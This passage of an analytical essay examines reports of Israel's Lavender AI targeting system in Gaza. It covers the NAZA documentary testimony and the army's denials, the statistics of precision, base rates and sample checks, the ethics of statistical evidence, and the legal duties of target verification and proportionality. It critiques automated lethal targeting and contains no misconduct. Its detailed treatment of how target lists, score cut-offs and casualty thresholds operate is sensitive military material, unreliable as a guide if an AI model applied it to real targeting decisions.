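The dispute intensified again in September 2026, when the documentary *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, opened at the Venice film festival. In an article also titled *‘NAZA’*, its directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), say that they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, on Tel Aviv rooftops over three years. They had already published some of the testimony in +972 and the Guardian, so the film is only partly new evidence.

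One officer said that in hundreds of cases he knew in real time that a family was at home. He could hear a television, a prayer, a crying baby or a man talking to his wife. He said he gave clearance to bomb anyway, because he understood the objective to be destruction. This failure differs from the 20-second check because the officer had detailed, current knowledge of the household. If his account is accurate, more time or information would not have changed his decisions.

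Abraham and Szor conclude that the killing of civilians was deliberate, and cite a UN commission that described the campaign as genocide. That description concerns the campaign and the intent behind it, so it does not settle how officers used Lavender. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reproduces the army's seven-point reply of 1 October 2026. The army denied ever planning or approving a strike likely to kill anything close to 500 civilians. It said that AI had never independently selected targets, and that binding directives had never automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk, such as 20 for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander. It also denied ignoring the results of its strikes, and said that its assessments had led to reviews of hundreds of incidents.

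The army's main objection to the witnesses is that intelligence staff see only the early stages of targeting and were guessing about the rest. Zlochin (2026) makes the same objection in a Jewish Chronicle opinion article, *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*. The objection is fair when an intelligence analyst describes a commander's reasoning or a lawyer's advice. It is much weaker against the officers' accounts of Lavender, because checking the identification is an early stage and was their own job. Abraham's sources also included A., who worked in a target operation room, and another officer who said they had personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes.

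The witnesses' anonymity is a weakness because outsiders cannot check what posts they held, but they have reason to want it. They told the directors that they feared retaliation, and *Netanyahu Orders Investigation and Prosecution of Israeli Soldiers in NAZA* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that in October Netanyahu ordered the investigation and prosecution of the soldiers in the film.

### Whether both accounts can be true

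*Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), an early attempt to reconcile the two accounts, found them at least partly consistent. In both, a person acts on what the software proposes. The article argues that Lavender's list could have been a useful starting point if the army had employed enough analysts to investigate each of the 37,000 people on it.

The accounts of how the army treated civilian deaths conflict less than they seem to. The Times reported that mid-ranking officers could approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians. The army denies that any directive authorised such strikes automatically. Both statements can be true if 20 was the limit of an officer's authority and he still had to weigh each strike below it. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, which relays the army's view, supports this reading. It reports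 that the army sometimes sets a formula for how many civilian deaths are acceptable per Hamas official, but never means it to lead to automatic approval. Some numerical limits therefore seem to have existed, and the dispute is over how officers used them. Abraham's sources said that officers applied them to all junior suspects without weighing the military value of killing each man. Under pressure, officers can easily come to treat a limit as permission. Whether a fixed number can be lawful even as a starting point is a separate question. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, presents an analysis that finds Lavender in breach of the laws of war.

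The accounts of Lavender are harder to reconcile. Abraham's sources described a test, an approval based on it, and a protocol with one remaining check. The army's account of its procedure and the officers' account of their practice could both be accurate if officers had skipped required steps, but the sources described an approved practice. If the army did approve it, the reduced checking was official policy for a time, and it is misleading to say that an independent examination was always required.

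The officers' accounts and the army's denial could be reconciled in several ways. Commanders may have given the approval as a wartime instruction without changing the written procedure, which would explain the army's careful reference to "binding directives". Or the six officers may have mistaken an instruction in their own units for an army-wide rule. Timing could also account for some of the difference, because the officers mostly describe the first weeks of the war and the army updated its statement three years later. However, the army used the word "never" in its October 2026 reply, which covers those first weeks too.

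On the public evidence, the officers' account of those weeks is more convincing than the army's, at least as a description of what some units did. It is specific, and parts of it are embarrassing to the officers themselves. The Times's interviews and the army's admission that the rules changed both support what the officers said about civilian deaths, and a recorded lecture by a serving officer supports what they said about scores and thresholds. Only anonymous testimony supports the claim of sweeping approval. An investigator could probably settle the matter quickly with access to the orders of October 2023 and to logs of how long each file was open and how many names analysts rejected.

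### What was left for each officer to decide

Even in the account that the army denies, a human officer approved every strike, but that approval decided rather little, as the five matters from the start of the comparison show.

| Matter | As officers and the Times described it | As the army describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a target | Every operative of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank | Members of organised armed groups and people who take a direct part in hostilities |
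| How certain the identification must be | A score above a movable threshold, and a check that the target was male | An analyst's own examination, which an intelligence officer approves |
| How much civilian harm is acceptable | For a junior operative, up to 15 or 20 deaths at first, with later changes | An individual assessment for each strike |
| Where and when the permission holds | Often whenever tracking software placed the target at home | Whatever the commander decides, after taking precautions |
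| Who approves | Mid-ranking officers, and the high command for some strikes with very high expected harm | An operational commander |

The middle column describes a mixture of standing authorisation and case-by-case approval. The army had decided in advance who counted as a target, how sure an officer had to be and how many civilians could die. For each strike, officers still checked whether the target was a man, whether he seemed to be at home and how many people were likely to be with him. The limit on civilian deaths sometimes stopped an attack, but officers did not re-examine whether the target was a fighter as part of these checks. The arrangement was stricter for strikes that endangered as many as 100 civilians, which the high command approved individually.

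Ben Daniel argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. This concern does not depend on his view of Israel's intentions. A record of 15,000 approvals, each perhaps with an officer's name beside it, looks like case-by-case approval. It shows 15,000 decisions if those officers could refuse a target because the evidence behind the score looked weak. But if they had to treat the score as an order, the decision about who was a fighter was made once, about two weeks into the war, based on a sample.

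## How often automated identification is wrong, and what a sample check can show

A commander who gives a standing authorisation based on software accepts the software's mistakes in advance, and so needs to know how many to expect. "Error rate" is ambiguous, because two common measures can differ widely for the same list. The false-positive rate is the share of people outside the category whom the system flags. Precision is the share of flagged people who belong to the category, and it is the measure that anyone about to attack the people on a list needs to know.

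Civilians usually far outnumber fighters, so even a very low false-positive rate can put many civilians on the list. Their share of the list depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of people scored who are actually fighters.

### An invented example

In this invented example, an army uses software to score 500,000 people, of whom 30,000 belong to an armed group, a base rate of 6 percent. With a strict cut-off, the software finds 90 percent of the members and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. The resulting list has 31,700 names, and 85 percent of them are members.

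The commander wants more targets, so his staff lower the cut-off. The software now finds 95 percent of the members but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. The list grows to 52,000 names, and only 55 percent of them are members. The last column of the table shows the results of using the strict cut-off in a region where the group has only 5,000 members.

| | Strict cut-off | Looser cut-off | Strict cut-off, fewer members |
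|---|---|---|---|
| People scored | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Members among them | 30,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| Members flagged | 27,000 | 28,500 | 4,500 |
| Non-members flagged | 4,700 | 23,500 | 4,950 |
| Names on the list | 31,700 | 52,000 | 9,450 |
| Precision | 85% | 55% | 48% |

Lowering the cut-off did more harm than the fall from 85 to 55 percent shows. It added 20,300 names, but only 1,500 of those people were members, so 93 percent of the additions were mistakes.

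In the region with fewer members, more than half the list is wrong although the software is as good as before. *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law* (Chiao, 2023) gives a similar example. A test catches 90 percent of the people who have some property and correctly clears 80 percent of those who do not. If 10 percent of the population has the property, a positive result is right only a third of the time. If 30 percent has it, the result is right about two thirds of the time. An army that tests its software in a district with many fighters will therefore overestimate how often its identifications are right in a district with few.

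People easily confuse the share of fighters who show some sign with the share of people showing that sign who are fighters. In *Demographic statistics in defensive decisions*, the philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger (2019) calculates that men committed about 80 percent of violent crimes in the United States in 2015, but only about 0.6 percent of American men committed one that year. Similarly, nearly all fighters may call known members of their group, while most people who call those members are relatives, neighbours or phone repairers.

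Calling a system "accurate" doesn't make any of this clear. In the invented example, a program that flagged nobody would correctly classify 94 percent of the population. A legislator who hears that a system is 90 percent accurate should ask which group of people that percentage was calculated from.

### Who decides where the cut-off goes

In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) distinguishes the facts that make someone a lawful target, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group, from proxies that tend to accompany those facts. A uniform is a very good proxy in a war between regular armies, but where fighters wear no uniform, software has to combine many weak proxies. In Wolf's hypothetical example with ten proxies, someone who shows all ten has a 90 percent chance of being a member of the armed group. The chance is perhaps 75 or 80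 percent for someone who shows nine and 70 percent for someone who shows eight.

Few real members fit the whole pattern. In another of Wolf's illustrations, 99 percent of people who fit it completely are members, but half of all members do not fit it completely. An army that requires a complete fit spares nearly all civilians but misses half the fighters. Accepting a partial fit catches more fighters but also flags more civilians. The same trade-off applies to facial recognition, which Israel reportedly also used in Gaza. Andersin (2025) explains in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* that the algorithm gives only a probability that two faces match, never a definite yes or no.

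Engineers can tell a commander what errors to expect at each cut-off, but he has to choose the cut-off himself, because the choice depends on how many civilians he is prepared to put at risk to identify one more fighter.

### What the reported sample could establish

According to Abraham's sources, the army approved the use of Lavender's lists after staff checked several hundred flagged names and found 90 percent of them correct. Because the staff sampled only people the software had flagged, their figure estimates precision and does not measure how many fighters the software missed.

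Any random sample can be unrepresentative by chance. The exact size of this one is not public, but if staff checked 300 names, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 percentage points either way. The true precision was then probably between 86.6 and 93.4 percent, and a list of 37,000 names would include roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people who did not belong on it. The central estimate is 3,700.

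An official could make the same 3,700 mistakes sound much rarer. If Lavender scored all 2.3 million residents of Gaza, it wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2 percent of the people who were not members. That figure would be accurate but of little use to someone deciding whether to bomb the houses on the list.

Halving the margin of error with a sample of 1,200 would not have helped much, because sampling error is probably the smallest problem with the 90 percent figure. The calculation assumes that staff drew the names at random, asked the right question and answered it correctly every time, and that nothing changed afterwards.

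Staff reportedly checked for affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its military wing because Hamas also employed police officers and civil defence workers. One of Abraham's sources asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or who used to belong but has left, is an operative. If ten of every 90 names that staff marked as correct belonged to civilian employees, precision for fighters would be 80 percent, and 7,400 of the 37,000 people would not be fighters.

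The result of a sample check also depends on who does the checking and what they look at. If the checkers relied on the same phone records as the software, they would tend to repeat its mistakes. If they noticed only half the mistakes on a list that was 20 percent wrong, they would report that it was 90 percent right.

The sample's result also applies only to the cut-off in force when staff drew it, and officers reportedly moved the cut-off. In the invented example, a check at the strict cut-off would give a figure of 85 percent. Officers using the looser cut-off might keep quoting that figure when the true figure was 55 percent.

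Even at a fixed cut-off, 90 percent is an average over strong and weak identifications. The phone repairer scored 83 where the threshold was 80, so he is among the weakest cases on the list. Suppose that 30 of the 300 sampled names were close to the threshold and that staff found 21 of them correct. Accuracy for that group would be 70 percent, with a margin of error of about 16 points either way. A sample large enough to estimate accuracy for the whole list can therefore be far too small to estimate it for the men near the threshold. If officers attack the highest scores first, the remaining names will also be less accurate than the average for the list.

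Wolf points out that a strike using software of this kind depends on two identifications. The software first classifies a person as a member, and the army then has to establish that the person it has located is the one classified. The reported sample tested only the classification, but phones in Gaza often changed hands, which could lead the army to the wrong person. If the classification and the tracking are each right 90 percent of the time, independently of each other, both are right in only 81 percent of cases. Just Security similarly argues that in SKYNET, an American programme for analysing phone metadata, doubt about a person's status enters at many levels of the process, so no single decision contains all of it.

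War can also make a test out of date. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, argue that it is almost impossible to assemble data that capture every aspect of a battlefield, and that one review before deployment is not enough for software that can change in use. Bombing also makes civilians change phones and addresses more often, and the Unit 8200 commander's book treats these changes as signs of membership. Software that uses these signs may flag more civilians in the third month of a war than in the second week, even if nobody changes the cut-off.

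None of this proves that the true figure was far below 90 percent. The checkers may have been strict and may have rejected some people who were fighters. But 90 percent was an estimate of one quantity at one moment, and the army reportedly treated it as a fixed property of the system. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that Israel's use of these tools had more to do with speed than accuracy.

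### Whether a group's rate can justify killing one person

Suppose the army had solved all these problems and knew that exactly 90 percent of the people on its list were fighters. Philosophers disagree about whether this would justify killing any particular person on it.

Much of the argument comes from the law of evidence. In a standard example that Chiao discusses, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nothing shows which one held back. Each prisoner is 99 percent likely to be guilty, yet many people think a court should not convict on that basis. They would accept an eyewitness, who may well be less reliable. Bolinger's *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence* describes the same puzzle with equal probabilities. A witness who is 80 percent likely to be right seems to justify believing that someone is guilty, but knowing that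 80 percent of his group are guilty does not.

The philosophers David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher explain the difference in terms of sensitivity. Evidence for a claim is sensitive if we would probably not have believed the claim had the claim been false. If the prisoner had not hit the guard, the witness would probably not have said that he did, but we would still have believed it based on the figure of 99 in 100.

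This test distinguishes between people with the same score. If the phone repairer were not a fighter, he would still call members of the group, because they are his customers, so his score would still be 83. Another man might score 83 partly because someone recorded him giving orders to a rocket crew. If he were not a fighter, that recording would probably not exist.

Chiao doubts that courts should reject statistical evidence in principle. Eyewitness evidence also depends on the generalisation that people usually recognise and remember faces correctly, and courts accept DNA evidence, which relies on how rare a profile is in the population. Chiao would judge a method by how well it tracks the truth over many cases, and a statistical method can track it better than a human one even if it fails in a particular case. The prison yard is also an unusual example, because convicting everyone present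 does nothing to identify the innocent man, whereas a scoring system at least distinguishes between people.

Bolinger objects that everyone belongs to countless groups, and it is always possible to define one that makes a person look guilty, such as the group made up of that person and 99 murderers. A group's rate is evidence about a member's conduct only if there is some reason to link membership with that conduct. Bolinger thinks violent gangs can pass this test, because people choose to join them and the same disposition may lead them to violence. An armed group would pass for the same reason. But the software picks out people who resemble members, whether or not they have joined, and someone can resemble members because of who his brother is, where he lives or what work he does. Bolinger also argues that traits a person cannot control should not decide whether he loses his right not to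 be harmed. She writes about self-defence between individuals and leaves institutions aside, but the argument seems at least as strong when an institution applies the same generalisation to a whole population.

Enoch and his colleagues add the practical argument that if courts convict on group rates, a person in a suspect group has less reason to obey the law, because his own conduct makes no difference to the verdict. Chiao replies that people also obey for moral and social reasons, and that the size of the effect will vary. In a war the effect could still be serious, because a man who believes he will be on the target list whatever he does has less reason to stay out of the fighting.

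### Membership, liability and the certainty needed to kill

The laws of war have traditionally allowed group judgements. Issacharoff and Pildes (2013), in *Targeted Warfare*, observe that armies used to define the enemy by status rather than by individual conduct. They argue that the legitimacy of force increasingly depends on individual responsibility. Many philosophers now ask whether a person is liable to be killed, meaning roughly that he has lost his right not to be killed. On that view, even a perfectly accurate membership score does not settle whether a member is liable, because it does not show what he has done.

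This standard might rule out war altogether if applied strictly, because war inevitably kills people who are not liable to be killed, a problem McMahan discusses in *Comment on "Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War"*. The practical dispute is therefore about how much risk of killing such a person is acceptable.

In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) argues that a soldier may not intentionally kill someone unless he reasonably believes that person is a combatant. This is a minimum, and the certainty required above it depends on how serious a mistake would be. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replaces the soldier's belief with the preponderance of the evidence, which normally means that the claim is more likely true than false. According to the article, a standard based on beliefs raises conceptual and practical problems.

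The looser list in the invented example shows why it matters whether such a minimum applies to a list as a whole or to each person on it. Of the people on the list, 55 percent are members, so a person drawn at random is just more likely than not to be one. But the people added only because staff lowered the cut-off have a 7 percent chance of being members. They fall far short of the minimum, and staff who know how the scores are distributed can see this. An authorisation that relies on the list's average still covers them, because the higher-scoring people raise that average.

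Lazar, in *In dubious battle*, rejects a fixed threshold such as proof beyond reasonable doubt and considers how to fit moral rules into decision theory, which weighs each possible outcome by its probability. Lazar argues elsewhere that the wrongness of a killing depends partly on the probability that the person killed is not liable. Other things being equal, this approach would require more certainty about a junior fighter than about a senior commander, because killing the junior fighter achieves less. An Israeli officer who defended the use of Lavender argued for accepting less certainty about junior fighters because analysts' time was scarce. A decision theorist would have to count that time too, but saving it would have to matter enough to outweigh the lives of the people whom closer checking would have spared.

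Bolinger attributes to Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen the view that people have a right to be judged on all the relevant evidence that is reasonably available. This is a better objection to relying on statistical evidence than the fact that it is statistical, which does not seem decisive by itself. An army that cannot learn anything more about a man has to act on probabilities or leave him alone. But if it could find out in ten minutes that he repairs phones, an accurate average for people like him is a poor reason not to check.

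### Whether software can make fewer mistakes than people

People also identify targets by probability. A soldier who sees a man with a rifle infers that he is a fighter, but the man may be a farmer or a guard. Just Security recounts an investigation by the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal of more than 100 coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017. They found that one in five strikes killed civilians, a rate more than 31 times what the coalition acknowledged. Some of the dead had been near a real target, but many appeared to be victims of flawed or outdated intelligence that mistook civilians for combatants. The findings show that human analysts are not a reliable benchmark, but the one-in-five rate is not comparable to Lavender's reported 10 percent, because it counts strikes that killed any civilian rather than strikes on the wrong person.

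Wolf sees no inherent reason for software to flag more civilians than people do. Computers are good at avoiding some common human mistakes. Software can use birth dates, addresses and family records to distinguish two men with the same name, and it can repeat the check whenever new data arrive. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war because it mistook it for another building. An automatic check against an accurate, current list of embassies should catch such an error.

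Cross-checking only helps if the sources are independent. Bolinger describes a fleet of vehicles that is 90 percent safe because it consists of nine minivans and one motorcycle. Once you know that you have the motorcycle, the 90 percent figure no longer applies. Similarly, a man's call records, location and contacts may all come from one phone. If he bought that phone second-hand from a fighter, all three will seem to confirm that he is a fighter because they share the same error.

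Assaad and Dorsey accept that AI could improve the protection of civilians if armies constrained it properly. They think the usual claims are reasonable only if armies build and test these systems with proper engineering discipline, and they judge from reports about Gaza that this has not happened. Andersin similarly concludes that facial recognition can make identification more accurate, but that its effectiveness depends on where an army uses it.

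A comparison of error rates also leaves out how many people each method lists. Suppose analysts working by hand misidentify 20 percent of their targets but can complete only 2,000 files, so they wrongly list 400 people. Software that is wrong half as often but produces 37,000 names will wrongly list 3,700. It will also correctly list about 33,000 fighters, compared with the analysts' 1,600, so an advocate can fairly say that it makes fewer errors per fighter identified. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on whether the army needed to attack the additional 35,000 people at all, which cannot be determined by testing accuracy.

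## The legal duty to verify a target and weigh civilian harm

The laws of war regulate how thoroughly the people who plan and order attacks must check a target, and how they must deal with doubt and weigh civilian harm. They set no maximum error rate for a target list. The main text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and covers wars between states.

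### What Additional Protocol I requires

Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. Attackers may target a civilian only while he or she takes a direct part in hostilities.

The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and property damage would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both sides of the comparison are forecasts, so an attack is judged by what the commander could reasonably have expected beforehand, not by how many people died. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), commanders must count foreseeable indirect harm and exclude speculative military advantage.

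Article 57 requires forces to take constant care to spare civilians. Those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is lawful. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and refrain from disproportionate attacks. Forces must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful or the harm would be excessive.

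The duty to take precautions to spare civilians is separate from the duty not to cause excessive civilian harm, so a proportionate attack can still be unlawful. If a strike would probably kill one bystander and waiting an hour would spare her without reducing the military advantage, the commander has to wait, even if one death would not have been excessive.

States generally understand "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. Sari (2026) recounts in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the states negotiating the Protocol rejected an absolute duty to identify targets correctly because they considered it unrealistic. A commander who attacks the wrong man after proper checks has therefore not necessarily breached Article 57, but skipping an easy check may breach it even if the man turns out to be a fighter.

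Wolf considers a precaution feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage it causes. On this view, an army must first measure how often its software is wrong, because the benefit of any further check depends on that. If a slower method halved the number of mistakes, it would remove 100 wrongly listed people from a list of 1,000 names with 200 mistakes, but only five from a list of the same length with ten mistakes. The army might have to accept the delay for the first list but not for the second.

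Software can also produce more names than analysts can check, and an army might then argue that careful checks are not feasible. The ICRC argues that an attacker who uses an autonomous weapon is not excused from taking a precaution that would have been feasible with a different weapon. Its paper excludes decision-support systems, but the same reasoning seems to apply to them. An army that chooses to list 37,000 people could attack fewer of them or take longer.

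### Which duties bind the United States and Israel

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel is not a party. Both are still bound by customary law, the rules that arise from what states generally do and accept as law. The ICRC considers the rules on conducting hostilities to be part of customary law as well as the treaty, and to apply both in wars between states and in wars with armed groups. Its study of customary law lists them as numbered rules.

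| Duty | Additional Protocol I | Customary rule, in the ICRC's numbering |
|---|---|---|
| Take constant care to spare civilians | Article 57(1) | 15 |
| Do everything feasible to verify the target | Article 57(2)(a)(i) | 16 |
| Choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm | Article 57(2)(a)(ii) | 17 |
| Refrain from disproportionate attacks | Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) | 14 and 18 |
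| Cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful | Article 57(2)(b) | 19 |
| Presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt | Article 50(1) | 6, in a weaker form |

The United States has criticised the study's methods, but it accepts that distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions are binding. The presumption of civilian status is more contested. The ICRC attributes the presumption itself to the Protocol. Where the Protocol does not apply, the ICRC says an attacker in doubt must assess whether there are enough indications to justify an attack. The Pentagon's 2015 law of war manual denied that customary law contained such a presumption, but the 2023 revision tells commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

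States also disagree about how much doubt should stop an attack, as Sari's comparison of their military manuals shows. Norway requires that the person is more likely than not to be a lawful target, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and Britain gives the person the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is substantial. The United States requires a good-faith belief that goes beyond "mere speculation". The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol is the strictest, requiring planners to seek more information even if the doubt is slight. Many lawyers consider this impractical in war.

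If 70 percent of people with the phone repairer's score are fighters, an attack on him could meet the Norwegian standard, but 70 percent is hard to call reasonable certainty. The people added to the invented list when staff lowered the cut-off each had a 7 percent chance of being members, which is too low for any of these standards. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) argues against treating the required certainty as a fixed threshold. Sari agrees, and thinks the certainty required depends on how much the attack would achieve and how harmful a mistake would be.

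### Which categories are lawful

The law does not limit by rank who can define a category of targets. During the negotiations, Switzerland and Austria held that only senior commanders could realistically carry out the duties in Article 57(2). States have since rejected that limit in practice, and the British manual extends the duties to anyone with discretion over how an attack is carried out. But no commander can make civilians lawful targets by naming a category. Declaring a force hostile instructs one's own soldiers but does not change anyone's legal status. "Affiliate", the term American officials used for most of the people killed in the first boat strike, is not a legal category of target.

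Verifying a target is difficult when an armed group wears no uniforms and its supporters may far outnumber its fighters. In 2009 guidance, the ICRC proposed a test of continuous combat function. Under this test, forces may attack a member of an organised armed group at any time if his lasting role is to take a direct part in hostilities, which includes preparing and commanding operations. Recruiters, fundraisers, propagandists and cooks remain civilians, and forces may attack them only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A fighter who permanently gives up his role regains protection from attack. The ICRC reasoned that armed groups rarely enlist people formally, so a person's role is the best way to tell a fighter from a supporter.

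Kenneth Watkin, formerly the senior lawyer of the Canadian forces, objected that the ICRC's test favours irregular groups, because it forbids attacks on an insurgent group's cook even though an enemy may attack an army's cook at any time. Other military lawyers add that intelligence often shows that someone belongs to a group without showing what he does there. Under the Pentagon's manual, formal or functional membership is therefore enough. Other critics think the test allows too much, because it lets forces kill a man asleep at home, although the Protocol removes a civilian's protection only "for such time" as he takes a direct part.

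The choice between these tests affects what software has to identify. Suppose the phone repairer does belong to the armed group, which pays him to repair its phones. He might be a lawful target under the American approach but probably not under the ICRC's, because his role is support. Staff reportedly checked Lavender's sample for affiliation with Hamas, not for a combat function.

Watkin's complaint about unequal treatment has some merit. But a regular army's cooks wear uniforms, whereas an attacker has to infer membership of a hidden group from signs that its members' relatives and customers also show. Evidence that a person has a combat role is less likely to mislead the attacker than those signs are.

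### Whether one check can cover a whole category

A commander can make a single decision that the fighters of a particular group are lawful targets, which Wolf treats as one stage of verification. Staff must then choose a method of identification and the signs it will rely on, classify each person and locate the right one. The duty to take precautions applies at every stage, because carelessness at one can undo careful work at another. In Wolf's example, lawyers correctly establish that a factory is a military target, but the pilots have orders to fly so high that they cannot tell it from civilian factories nearby.

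Sari similarly divides verification into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the law allows an attack on such a target, and confirming that the person about to be attacked is the one who was checked. A commander can settle the legal status of a category in advance, but the final confirmation must concern a particular person. As an example, Sari writes in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that knowing rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish whether a sensor has found a launcher or an ice-cream van.

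The wording of Article 57 supports this, because it requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked". Several judgments that Sari cites from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also support it. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the appeal judges refused to infer from the character of a zone that attacks there were lawful. They required the distinction between civilians and combatants to be made case by case.

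Forces must also keep their verification of a target current. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, putting a person on an approved list does not complete this duty, and Norway requires forces to identify him again if they lose sight of him. A presidential approval that lasts a year, as under the American rules of 2022, can therefore authorise forces to search for someone, but they must still verify the target before they strike.

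None of this prohibits standing authorisations. Someone has to verify each target, but the commander who granted the authorisation does not have to make a new decision each time. Where fighters wear no uniform, whoever does the verifying has to establish whether the records behind a target's score show that he is a fighter, and hearing a male voice is not enough to establish that.

A defender of automated identification could argue that the software already examines each person. Sari's analysis partly supports this, since a machine can perform part of the verification by comparing data with a stored profile. The army must still do everything feasible to verify the target. Sari concludes that, other things being equal, people must verify the target themselves if they could do so with more certainty than the machine. An army that relies on a score alone therefore has to show that further human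 checks would have added too little certainty or would not have been feasible.

### Whether a casualty threshold can replace the assessment

A civilian-casualty threshold is acceptable as a limit on an officer's authority to approve strikes. If a major may approve strikes expected to kill up to two civilians, and a general must decide on any expected to kill more, the major still has to judge whether one or two deaths would be excessive. The threshold cannot replace that judgement, because the proportionality rule compares civilian harm with military advantage and the threshold limits only the harm.

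Suppose a commander decides how many expected civilian deaths he would accept in an attack on each of three kinds of junior fighter. The law gives no such figures, but he settles on five for a man about to fire a rocket at a town, one for a courier and none for a guard at an empty store. If he sets the limit for all junior fighters at the average, which is two, his officers can attack the guard even when they expect to kill two civilians, which he considers excessive. The limit must be zero, the lowest of his figures, for every strike within it to be proportionate.

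Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two American military lawyers, defended the legality of autonomous weapons in 2013. They thought programmers could in theory set maximum levels of civilian harm for particular targets, but that the levels would have to be conservative and people would need to adjust them as the battle changed. The ICRC says the user of an autonomous weapon must make sure that any strike it might carry out would be proportionate.

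A limit on deaths also leaves out other harm that the rule includes, so a strike that kills no civilians but cuts off a hospital's electricity counts as zero. Commanders must minimise harm before they ask whether the remainder is excessive, so an officer who expects three deaths under a limit of 20 must still look for a way to cause none. The limit may discourage him from looking, because his strike is already well within it.

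One defence of a high limit on civilian deaths per strike is that killing each junior fighter contributes to a campaign to wear down the group. Several states assess the military advantage of an attack "as a whole" rather than of its separate parts. The ICRC replies that such an attack must be a finite event with defined limits, such as a coordinated raid on an air-defence system. In any case, a commander who counts the benefit of killing 1,000 fighters should also count the civilians killed in all 1,000 strikes, and checking each strike against a limit does not produce that total.

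Numerical limits on civilian deaths protect civilians when they apply in addition to the assessment of each strike. Under the ICRC's commentary, commanders have a fairly broad margin of judgement on proportionality, which makes their assessments hard to review. A low limit is easy to check, and it stops a frightened or vengeful officer from persuading himself that ten deaths are worthwhile. If Israeli officers allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in strikes on junior fighters without weighing each strike, as some have claimed and the army denies, they did not make the assessment that the law requires.

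### Who must be able to stop an attack

Article 57(2)(b) does not name the person who must cancel an attack. Sari reports that the drafters separated the duties of those who launch an attack from those of the planners because earlier observations may be partly wrong and circumstances may have changed. The duty to cancel is therefore of little use unless the people with the latest information can carry it out. A commander who reserves the power to approve strikes must still let others stop them. For example, a drone pilot who sees children enter a targeted house must be able to halt the attack without asking for permission.

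An operator with authority to stop an attack needs a recent view of the target and the people nearby, not just a score and a map. He also needs time to react and a weapon he can still hold back or divert. The duty to stop an attack applies when a problem "becomes apparent", but a commander cannot avoid it by leaving the attack unmonitored. The ICRC says forces must gather information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. It adds that instructions issued beforehand "will not, on their own, constitute sufficient precautions".

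A machine can do some of this checking. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that searches an area for enemy radars and dives onto them, aborts its attack if the radar stops emitting. But a weapon that sensed only radar signals would not detect civilians nearby. Sari sees three ways to handle civilians entering the area after launch: the weapon can send its sensor data to a person and let them decide, assess proportionality itself, or break off whenever civilian harm seems possible. Asking a person takes time, current systems are not good enough to assess proportionality, and a weapon that breaks off every time will miss many lawful targets.

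### Whether someone must decide at the time of attack

The Protocol does not mention approval procedures, such as a required number of signatures or a minimum time for review. On the permissive reading, an army may therefore organise its decisions as it likes if it takes the required care and its attacks are lawful. Schmitt and Thurnher argued along these lines that what matters is whether a person reasonably decided to use an autonomous weapon, given what he knew about the weapon and the place where it would operate. He can make that decision before any particular target appears. By the same logic, a standing authorisation is lawful if the commander can reasonably expect the strikes under it to comply with the law.

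Sari agrees that Article 57 does not reserve any part of verification for human beings. In principle, a machine that holds fire when its confidence is too low applies the rule on doubt correctly. But Sari is stricter about timing than the permissive reading, because he holds that verification must continue until the particular target is known and that assessing proportionality requires knowing that target's surroundings. He therefore rejects the ICRC's position that people must complete every legal assessment before they activate an autonomous weapon. He argues that this requirement would make every weapon that chooses its own targets unlawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not accept.

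The Israeli legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti do accept it. In a 2016 essay they borrowed a principle from administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers. An official who decides about an individual must genuinely consider that individual's case, and may not commit himself in advance so rigidly that he cannot respond to unusual facts. Lieblich and Benvenisti think a state owes the same consideration to people it may kill. An autonomous weapon only carries out choices that people made earlier, so nobody exercises discretion when it attacks.

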